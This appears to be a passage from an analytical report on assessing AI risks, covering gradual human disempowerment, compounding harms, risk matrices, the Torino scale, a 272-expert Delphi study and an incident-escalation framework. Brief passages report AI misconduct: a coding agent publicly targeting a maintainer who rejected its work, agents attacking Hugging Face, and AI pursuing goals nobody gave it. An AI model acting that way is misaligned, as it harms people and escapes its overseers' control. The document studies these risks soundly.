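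Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly but much weaker evidence that societies fail to recover, because most economies recovered within a few years and the same connections helped distribute vaccines worldwide.

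### Losing influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy. They think a less visible reason matters more: these institutions have never been able to work without people.

Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and firms would have less reason to produce what those people need.

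States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and it makes even a dictator depend on people who might refuse an order. If automated systems generated the tax revenue and did the policing and administration, both that incentive and that dependence would weaken.

Cultures need people to pass them on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that wrote, spread and consumed ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

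This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies and countries that keep people in charge of decisions act more slowly and lose ground to those that use AI instead. Some remedies also create a new dependence. For example, a government that taxed AI firms and paid everyone an income would protect people from poverty, but it would also leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

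Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be comfortable, even rich, but they have less and less control over what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

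The closest real comparison is *rentier states*, whose governments rely on income from oil or similar sources and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty as a result. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for public services and government jobs, although citizens have little say in how they are governed. The comparison is therefore better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that the institutions in place when the money arrives matter. This fits the paper's more useful proposal, to tax AI while governments still need their citizens.

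The economic step is also uncertain. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that someone must receive the gains from automation, and that who receives them depends on conditions in many markets. If pension funds or the public owned much of the AI industry, people could keep their spending power after losing their wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership might help, but cite the English landowners who lost power to industrialists despite starting from a strong position.

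### The slow handover, step by step

Case 4 covers only the beginning and end of the handover. The table below adds the steps in between. The mechanisms come from Kulveit and colleagues, and the dates are invented.

| Years | What happens | Can people still reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Banks and employers let AI screen applicants because it is quicker and cheaper | Easily. The staff who used to do the work are still there |
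| 5–8 | They stop training beginners for work that AI will do | Yes, with several years of training, while experienced staff can still teach |
| 9–12 | AI selects and writes most of the news | Yes, but fewer people learn that there is anything to reverse |
| 13–16 | Taxes on AI firms replace most income tax, and AI decides benefit claims and appeals | Only through new laws, which the firms that now fund the state oppose |
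| 17–20 | Courts, payments and policing cannot run without AI, and rival countries depend on it too | No, as the case is defined. Stopping would cut off pensions and leave the country behind its rivals |

People first lose the staff who could do the work, then the knowledge that something is wrong, and finally the political power to change it. Their legal rights may stay the same throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can keep the authority and the physical means to switch a system off, yet be unable to use them because it has no workable alternative. Prevention is cheapest in years 5 to 8, when keeping trained people in reserve looks like a waste of money.

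The steps could come in another order. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture comes first, because people's values shape how they govern the economy and the state. It treats the political effects of social media recommendations as proof that this process has begun, though the evidence for those effects is more mixed than the paper suggests.

The last row is the weakest. People accept enormous losses in wars and emergencies, and they have rebuilt courts and currencies from almost nothing. Case 4 assumes that they could not do so here. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why it would be hard, but they don't prove that it would be impossible.

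### Do harms compound, or do societies adapt?

The most detailed reply to both accounts is sociological. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes harms worse but leave out feedback that corrects them, such as people organising when they lose their work or freedom. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters' union demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their institutions differ so much, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

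The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but expect AI-powered policing to predict and prevent it. Still, neither account explains well enough why such corrections would fail, and Jedlička does not show that they would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a government may come out stronger after suppressing a revolt, and that past luck does not guarantee safety from systems cleverer than people.

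Societies may also adapt to the wrong problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that keep rescuing visibly collapsing industries while people's wider role in the economy shrinks unnoticed.

A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a society collapses if its unrepaired damage exceeds 100 points. New AI harms add 2 points a year, and institutions repair 20% of the existing damage each year. Damage then levels off at 10 points. But existing damage may also cause more damage, as when distrust slows down repairs. If it grows by a fraction *g* each year in this way, the total levels off at

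2 ÷ (0.20 − *g*).

| Yearly growth of existing damage (*g*) | Damage levels off at | Time to repair half of an extra shock | Can society survive a 70-point shock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 3 years | Yes |
| 10% | 20 points | 7 years | Yes |
| 15% | 40 points | 14 years | Not after about 28 years |
| 20% | Never | Never | Not after about 15 years |

New harms add 2 points a year in every row, so an assessor who graded only those harms could not tell the safe society from the one heading for collapse. The outcome depends on whether repair stays ahead of the spread of damage, and by how much.

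Nobody has measured these rates for a real society, which would have more than one rate of repair. AI might also speed up repairs, for instance by finding faults in a power grid. Kasirzadeh leaves simulations and danger thresholds to later research, so her account shows only that harms could compound in this way. Sienicki and Sienicki are similarly cautious about adaptation. Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy became safer as institutions learned from experience, so adaptation is possible, but it may come too late.

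### Survival, capacity and agency

Even if harms do compound, the result may be terrible without being existential. In their failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki count humanity's permanent loss of any one of three things as existential: biological survival, *civilisational capacity*, or *agency*. Civilisational capacity is the ability to sustain or rebuild a viable human civilisation, though not necessarily the present one. Agency is meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, along with realistic ways to regain that influence.

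| Outcome | Survival | Civilisational capacity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 3, the blackout | Kept by humanity | Kept | Kept |
| Perfect storm, if survivors rebuild | Kept by humanity | Lost, then regained | Probably regained |
| Perfect storm, if they never can | Uncertain | Lost | Probably lost |
| Case 4, the slow handover | Kept | Kept | Lost, as the case is defined |
| Absolute disempowerment | In danger | Lost to people, though machines may prosper | Lost |

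The perfect storm and the slow handover (Case 4) therefore depend on different doubtful claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first assumes that survivors could never rebuild. Nothing needs rebuilding in the slow handover, which assumes instead that people could never regain control.

Sienicki and Sienicki also show why a common way of estimating existential risk leaves Case 4 out. An analyst might multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that humanity never recovers from it. The full sum has a second part:

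P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe).

If a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and a 10% chance of then leading to an existential outcome, the chance of an existential outcome by that route would be 1%. A further 2% chance of a permanent handover without a catastrophe would raise the total to 3%. These figures are only an example, as Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates.

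Whether a comfortable life without influence counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on values. Most people in history had almost no say in the direction of civilisation, and many would choose good health and plenty over a vote that rarely decides anything. Kulveit and colleagues reply that humanity would lose an enormous part of its potential if it could no longer direct resources to its own ends, even if nobody's life got worse.

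A stronger reason is that a society that had permanently lost control of its institutions might be unable to correct errors it had not yet recognised, however comfortable its members were. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have seen as a problem. Many of those attitudes later changed.

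Case 4 rates very unevenly on the three parts of severity. Its gravity is low for most individual decisions, which people can often reverse, but high for the permanent loss of any say in how they are governed. In scale, it affects a whole population.

Case 4 does not fit clearly into one level of the five-level rubric. For democratic norms, the rubric lists weakened institutions at level 3 and global democratic collapse at level 5. In Case 4, elections may continue but have little effect. An assessor who looked at whether elections still took place would choose level 3, while one who looked at whether they still had any effect could choose level 5 if the handover were worldwide.

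The effect of elections is the better guide because the harm is people's loss of influence. By that measure, the handover in a single country would be a severe political loss but not an existential catastrophe, since people elsewhere would still govern themselves and could offer help or an example. It would be existential only if it spread worldwide. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to spread it, but Jedlička's point about different institutions is the best reason to doubt that it would reach every country.

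### Measuring what incident scales miss

The Incident Tracker grades events one at a time, and most of Case 4 consists of ordinary decisions that nobody would report. Better reporting would not fix this, because lost resilience harms nobody until a shock arrives. A grader then sees the damage from the shock but has no record of the decline that made the damage worse.

Adding up the incidents can also give the wrong total. Sienicki and Sienicki show that expected losses can be added even when the events are connected, as long as each figure already includes the effects of the others. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals does 10 points of harm when the phones work, and a phone failure does 10 when the hospitals work. If the two together do 50 because ambulances cannot find patients, adding the separate grades misses 30 points.

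Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking whole systems instead. Their economic measures include labour's share of national income, AI's share, and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. For culture, they would track how much widely read or watched material comes from people, and for politics, how complex laws become and how much AI helps write and apply them. Most of these measures show how much people use AI, not how much influence they have lost. Judges in a court could have AI draft every judgment, for example, and still often reject the drafts.

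More direct tests would check whether people can still change the outcome. Officials could record how often appeals succeed, or whether votes and strikes still alter policy where AI does much of the work. A bank could process loans without AI for a week and count how many it completed. Governments could compare how long services take to recover from similar shocks. In the calculation above, the time to repair half the damage rises from 3 years to 14 before the society can no longer survive the large shock, so slower recovery could serve as an early warning.

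Researchers have begun with individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants for signs of disempowerment, such as users coming to hold false beliefs about reality. Some users treated the assistant as an authority, and some appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time in user feedback data, but the researchers could not determine why. Feedback data may not represent ordinary use, and the study does not measure whether institutions still respond to people.

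Such measurements could count against the accumulative and disempowerment accounts, which are otherwise hard to refute. Whenever society survives a shock, a defender of the accumulative account can say that the threshold is still ahead. Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity to hide the loss of influence, so good economic news cannot prove them wrong. But they also predict that the less institutions need people, the less they will respond to them. If AI took over much of the work in several countries while votes, strikes and court cases changed policy as often as before, that prediction would look doubtful. Likewise, Kasirzadeh's account would look much weaker if AI harms accumulated for years and societies still recovered from shocks as quickly as ever.

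The claim that a loss is permanent is harder to test. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove recovery is impossible, and the practical tests can show only how difficult the loss has already become to reverse.

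## Likelihood, and how the factors are combined into one rank

To decide which harms to prevent first, an assessor has to judge how likely each harm is as well as how severe, then combine these judgments into a single rank. The four common rules for combining them can put the same two harms in opposite orders.

### Four rules for two harms

The most familiar rule multiplies the probability of a harm by the loss it would cause. The result, called the *expected loss*, is the average yearly loss over a very long run of similar years. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to set priorities this way.

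Suppose the voice fraud in Case 2 has a 90% chance of happening in a given year and the blackout in Case 3 has a 5% chance. The expected loss from the fraud is 0.90 × $150 million, or $135 million. The expected loss from the blackout is 0.05 × $5 billion, or $250 million, plus 0.05 × 200 deaths, or 10 deaths. The blackout ranks first on financial loss alone, without assigning a dollar value to the deaths.

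That order depends on the 5% chance of a blackout. If the chance were below 2.7%, the blackout's expected financial loss would be smaller than the fraud's. Banks and police see enough fraud to estimate how often it happens, but nobody has a long record of blackouts caused by AI-written malware, so an assessor might be unable to tell a 5% chance from a 2% one. The average can also mislead, because the blackout costs nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $5 billion in the other. A large insurer can spread such a loss over many unrelated policies, but a region with one power grid can't.

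In a *risk matrix*, the assessor sorts likelihood into a few bands and severity into a few levels, then looks up the priority in the cell where they meet. The assessor needs only the right band, not an exact probability. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and over 25%. For malicious acts, the bands apply to the chance over two years. If each year is independent of the last, the fraud has a 99% chance of happening at least once in that period, which puts it in the top band. The blackout's chance is about 10%, one band lower. Both harms are "severe" on the five-level rubric, so a matrix combining these bands with that rubric would rank the fraud higher, although its expected loss is little more than half the blackout's.

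Some assessors instead grade a harm by its worst factor, as in the five-level rubric. The UK Government scores impact this way, using the worst of seven dimensions, which include human welfare, essential services and the economy. This prevents six mild effects from diluting one terrible one. But it also gives the blackout and the fraud the same grade, even though the blackout is severe in deaths, money and infrastructure and the fraud is severe only in money.

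The last rule gives strict priority to irreversible harm. The assessor compares harms by irreversibility first and considers other factors only to break a tie. The blackout ranks above the fraud because nobody can bring back the 200 people it kills, while a bank can refund most victims of fraud. It would still rank higher if it killed one person, or if its chance were one in a million. The United Nations rule that puts severity before probability is a milder version.

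| Rule | Case 2, the voice fraud | Case 3, the blackout | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $135 million a year | $250 million and 10 deaths a year | Blackout |
| Matrix of bands | Severe, top likelihood band | Severe, second likelihood band | Fraud |
| Worst factor | Severe | Severe | Neither |
| Priority for irreversible harm | Mostly refundable | 200 permanent losses | Blackout |

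An organisation should choose its rule for combining the factors before it sees the cases, because an assessor who chooses the rule afterwards can decide which harm ranks first. Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by the size of the loss, is the best starting point when someone can estimate both and the losses are small compared with what society can absorb. It becomes harder to defend as the loss grows and the probability shrinks, and people disagree about whether tiny chances of vast losses should dominate the ranking.

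### How a matrix reverses the order

The matrix went wrong because it discarded too much information. The fraud is 18 times as likely as the blackout, and the blackout costs 33 times as much as the fraud, but the matrix put them one band apart on likelihood and in the same band on cost. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this "range compression". He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They can also rate the smaller risk higher, as this one did.

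Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when more severe hazards are also less frequent. For example, suppose frequency and severity are each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard is a high risk if it is high on both scales, a medium risk if it is high on only one, and a low risk if it is low on both. Now suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity.

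- A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15. The matrix rates it medium, and the product is 0.09.
- A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35. The matrix rates it low, but the product is 0.14.

Every risk rated medium in this example is smaller than every risk rated low, so a manager who followed the matrix would do worse than one who chose at random.

Real hazards often follow this pattern loosely, in that the more severe ones tend to be rarer. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect this in many, if not most, uses of a risk matrix, because people have already worked to make the worst hazards rare. AI harms look similar so far, with frequent scams and few disasters.

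Vatanpour and colleagues tested this criticism of risk matrices on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood. The more serious infections did tend to be rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix put risks that differed a thousandfold into the same low category, but in the real data it never rated a smaller risk medium and a larger one low. Such reversals appeared only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the same trend. They concluded that managers should use a matrix to inform their decisions but not to determine them.

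The two scales also have steps of different sizes. Each of the UK's likelihood bands is about five times as likely as the one below, while the middle levels of the rubric's money column each span a factor of 100. It therefore takes about three steps of likelihood (5 × 5 × 5 = 125) to match one step of severity. A matrix that combined the two scales and treated every step as equal would give likelihood about three times the weight it should have. Correcting the weights would not fix the blackout's ranking, because both harms are at the same severity level and the matrix does not show the difference between them.

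Narrower impact levels would at least let the matrix show that the blackout is worse than the fraud. On the UK's own impact scale, "moderate" covers up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The fraud would be moderate at most, and the blackout should rank higher because its costs are in the billions.

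A risk's rank also depends on how finely the assessor divides it. Suppose the 5% chance of a blackout is spread evenly over 20 possible targets, and the assessor lists each separately. Each entry has a yearly chance of 0.25%, or about 0.5% over two years, and drops two bands. The total danger is the same, but it now looks like 20 minor risks. Expected losses avoid this problem because the 20 small figures add up to the original one.

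People also disagree about where to put a risk in a matrix, and misread the finished matrix. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Union's food safety agency, cites research by Bull and Watt in which people rated the same hazards very differently. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested 2,699 people on invented flood risks and found that a matrix was not always clearer than a short paragraph. Readers understood uneven bands better when the labels ran 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than when they ran from 1 to 5.

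Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 faults and recommends replacing the matrices with fully quantitative assessment. Koessler and Schuett disagree in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review for companies trying to build AI with general, human-like abilities. They strongly recommend matrices, which are easy to use and let a company compare catastrophic risks with its other risks. If the likelihood is too uncertain, they suggest replacing it with vulnerability, which is roughly how exposed the company or society is.

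Krisper's argument is the stronger one for the fraud, where numbers exist. For the blackout, a precise probability would be a guess, and using a band at least makes the uncertainty clear. A matrix is good enough to separate trivial risks from serious ones, but an assessor should not use it to choose between two serious risks in neighbouring cells.

Some harms don't belong on the grid. The UK Government uses it to plot *acute* risks, which are events that start and end, such as floods and attacks. It classes the evolving impact of AI as a *chronic* risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it separately. Officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks make it worse. The slow handover in Case 4 would fit the chronic category far better than any cell in the grid, because a gradual process can't be given a yearly probability.

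### From asteroids to AI

Astronomers already combine likelihood and severity in a single scale. Richard Binzel, a professor at MIT, devised the Torino scale to tell the public how much concern a newly found asteroid deserves. According to *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), the level depends on the probability of a collision and the energy the object would release, and astronomers should always report the level with the date of the close approach. The table condenses the wording on NASA's page, also called *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*.

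| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | No real chance of a collision, or an object too small to matter |
| 1 | Green | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| 2–4 | Yellow | Deserves astronomers' attention; levels 3 and 4 need at least a 1% chance of local or regional destruction |
| 5–7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation (5) or global catastrophe (6 and 7) |
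| 8–10 | Red | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

Levels usually fall as astronomers gather more observations. Asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, and WOKV, a US radio station, reported at the time that no object had ever risen above level 4. Further observations then lowered the asteroid's level to 0. Early warnings of this kind frightened people, which Binzel said in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* was "the opposite of what was intended". Astronomers therefore rewrote the descriptions to explain that new data would most likely rule out the threat.

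Binzel accepted that no single number can perfectly represent a problem with several dimensions. The Torino scale ranks a certain strike that destroys one locality (level 8) above an uncertain threat of global catastrophe (level 7 at most), even though the expected loss from the uncertain threat could be thousands of times greater.

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a version for AI on Science 2.0, a science blogging site. He uses five bands of likelihood:

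- very low: 0.0001 or less, which is one in 10,000;
- low: 0.0001 to 0.01;
- medium: 0.01 to 0.1;
- high: 0.1 to 0.5;
- very high: 0.5 or more.

Severity has three levels. Low-severity threats have limited effects and score from 0 to 4. Medium-severity threats could cause major disruption to society and score from 4 to 8. Threats to humanity's existence score 10 if their probability is above one in 10,000, and 9 if it is lower.

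This reverses the Torino scale, which gives more weight to certainty. An existential threat with a one-in-a-billion chance would score 9, above a major social disruption that was almost certain. Dorigo says he wants to direct attention to the threats with the greatest product of likelihood and severity, but his top two levels follow the rule of strict priority. The fraud and the blackout would both count as low severity, because neither affects humanity as a whole. Since only likelihood separates threats within that level, the fraud would again come first.

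Experts can calculate an asteroid's orbit and estimate its energy. Dorigo has no such measurements for AI and calls his assessments "totally arbitrary". He warns against using them to allocate resources and hopes that disagreement over the numbers will start a useful discussion. That is a reasonable purpose for a list of scores, but people can easily mistake a score out of ten for a measurement once someone repeats it without the warning.

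Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) propose colours instead of numbers in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*. Each colour stands for a range of probabilities of human extinction in the next 100 years, and most of the ranges are wide because estimates are uncertain. They match the colours to six levels of response that other researchers had suggested.

| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Matching response | Their example |
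|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Projects as large as the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10% to 100% | Rationing and sweeping regulation | Loss of control over AI |
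| Purple | Imminent | An economy organised for survival, as in wartime | A crisis like that over Cuba in 1962 |

The scale also covers smaller disasters, because they could set off events that end in extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger assume, based on their own estimates, at least a 1% chance of extinction after any catastrophe that kills a billion people, and a 10% chance after a collapse of civilisation. Cases 1 to 3 are all far too small to appear on the scale.

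AI's red rating has a weaker basis than the table suggests. In a more detailed grid, Turchin and Denkenberger give AI that does not share human aims a 1% to 10% chance of ending all life on Earth, which would be orange on probability alone. They allow experts to raise a colour for other reasons, such as the size of the loss, and, when a risk's probability is unknown, to choose its colour according to the response it requires. But if AI is rated red because it needs sweeping regulation, the rating cannot also be a reason for that regulation.

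### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues replaced one author's guesses with those of a large panel. They ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026.

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Each member needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers gave them 24 risks to rate, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's. Members rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

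For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the rubric's five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. An expert could therefore record that fraud would probably do moderate damage and had a small chance of doing much more. A matrix would not allow this, because the assessor must give each risk a single severity and a single likelihood.

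The experts did this for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no measures aimed at AI. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
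|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems too early.

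Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had a chance above 10%: the three shown in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The largest reductions were for risks that started high. For example, the chance of catastrophe from AI with conflicting goals fell by 8 percentage points to 9%. Experts may have thought these risks easier to reduce, but a high figure can also fall further. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in one sentence to avoid steering the answers, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. The reductions are therefore not evidence that any particular policy would work.

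The panel also judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, and rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. It gave most responsibility for acting to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. The researchers asked about harm to AI systems themselves but left it out of the main results because the rubric didn't cover it and experts interpreted the question differently.

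### How far to trust the percentages

The order of the top five means little, because their average severities differ by at most 0.05 points and their intervals overlap heavily. Competitive dynamics would fall from joint first to fourth if the ranking used the chance of catastrophe instead.

Like the AIH score, average severity treats the steps between levels as equal. A risk certain to do level 3 harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. The chance of catastrophe is more useful for anyone who cares mainly about disasters.

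That figure is an average of opinions, so it can hide disagreement. If 80 experts gave a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and 20 gave it 95%, the average would be 20.6%, although no one gave an estimate near that. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The intervals in the table only show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so the true value could lie outside them.

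The averages may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and each respondent rated only the risks in their own field. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. The survey format may also have raised the averages, because people who divide points among listed options tend to favour equal shares, which here would put 20% on catastrophe. That could help explain why even the mildest-sounding risks never fell below 5%.

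The rubric counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, just as it does a million deaths or permanent authoritarian rule. A loss of that size over five years is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in one year. One panellist doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, a rate that would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. The researchers did not record which kind of harm each expert had in mind, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is a chance of mass death.

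This weakens the conclusion in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable" and require action. The frameworks cited in the full study come from dam safety. A dam engineer estimates the chance of one kind of event, a failure that drowns the people below, using evidence from other dams. The comparison is a good reason to take the panel's figures seriously, but it does not justify using the same cut-off for an economic loss spread across the world.

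It would also be wrong to add the risks together, because they are not independent. A race between companies could lead to the release of a model with dangerous capabilities, which terrorists then use to make a weapon. That one catastrophe would count under three of the panel's headings. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. For the panel's risks, with enough overlap, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance and warn against inferring it.

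The average number of risks that cause a catastrophe is easier to calculate, because averages can be added even when the risks are connected. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance and the other six at least 5%, so the average is at least 1.8 + 0.3, or 2.1. If none of the 24 risks has caused a catastrophe by 2030, that will be evidence against the panel's estimates, but only weak evidence, since connected risks tend to cause catastrophes together or not at all.

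Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, and Saeri and colleagues cite figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. In those forecasts, a catastrophe had to kill 800 million people, and a $100 billion loss alone did not qualify. Someone could consistently believe that AI has a 20% chance of causing a $100 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, so the gap does not prove that either group is wrong. In one of the tournaments, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, but that question covers a much longer period.

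Saeri and colleagues also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. The forecasting question they cite covers 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, so its threshold is a thousand times lower than theirs for deaths and twice as high for money. Agreement between answers to such different questions is weak support for their results. A fair test would have superforecasters and specialists forecast the same event, with separate questions for deaths and financial losses.

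All these estimates are also getting old. The tournament that produced the 3% figure published its results in 2023, and the Delphi panel finished eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Experts asked today might give different figures, particularly for AI that pursues goals nobody gave it.

The experts' concerns did not always match their severity ratings. In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence and trusting AI in emergencies, ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity.

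The two questions went to different groups, since only experts on overreliance rated its severity. People outside the field may know overreliance mainly from alarming news stories. The rubric could also be at fault, because it has no column for people's ability to think and decide for themselves. An expert who believed that overreliance would slowly weaken that ability in millions of people could choose it as a top concern but could not record that reason on the rubric.

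## What the levels are attached to: past harms, uses or model capabilities

The 272 experts graded types of risk, but a regulator or company can't ban or recall a type of risk. To act, it has to attach its levels to something more definite, usually a past incident, a use of AI, or a model's abilities. This choice can matter more than the wording of the levels, because a harm gets no grade if it doesn't show up in what the assessor grades.

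### Grading incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They took many of its parts from older rules for reporting epidemics, nuclear accidents and computer failures at banks. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. *Causation*: did AI help to cause the incident, and how certain is that?
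2. *Scope*: do existing laws exclude this kind of incident, as many exclude military uses?
3. *Immediate escalation*: did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these sends the incident straight to the top, even if nobody has suffered harm yet.
4. *Pattern*: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor grades them together.
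5. *Harm*: what kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. *Spread*: does containing the harm require countries to work together?
7. *Irreversibility*: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. *Near miss*: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that other systems share?

The assessor then escalates the incident, sends out an alert or discards it. Escalation normally requires either one of the immediate triggers or a severe harm that crosses borders. Discarding an incident means only that other countries need not respond, so the assessor could discard a national disaster.

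Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten incidents. It escalated five: a spying campaign by Chinese-linked hackers using Claude Code, sexual deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a set of Russian-funded fake news operations, and a network of websites that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data. Two led to alerts. One was an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and the other was a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

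The framework discarded the other three cases, one of which is worrying. Indian authorities had stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The case failed the first criterion, so it was never tested against the third, which is meant for such weapons. Officials who suspect a weapons plot can't wait until they have established what caused it. A lower standard of proof for weapons would fix this, and the framework already allows for degrees of confidence about causation.

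The deepfake and psychological harm cases exposed a different weakness in the scale, which has no rule for combining categories of harm. Grok's users were making about 6,700 sexual images an hour at the peak. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Each case scored level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none. Both cases were escalated only because the assessors judged each to be severe as a whole. That seems the right result, but the scale's wording doesn't support it, and another team could have decided differently.

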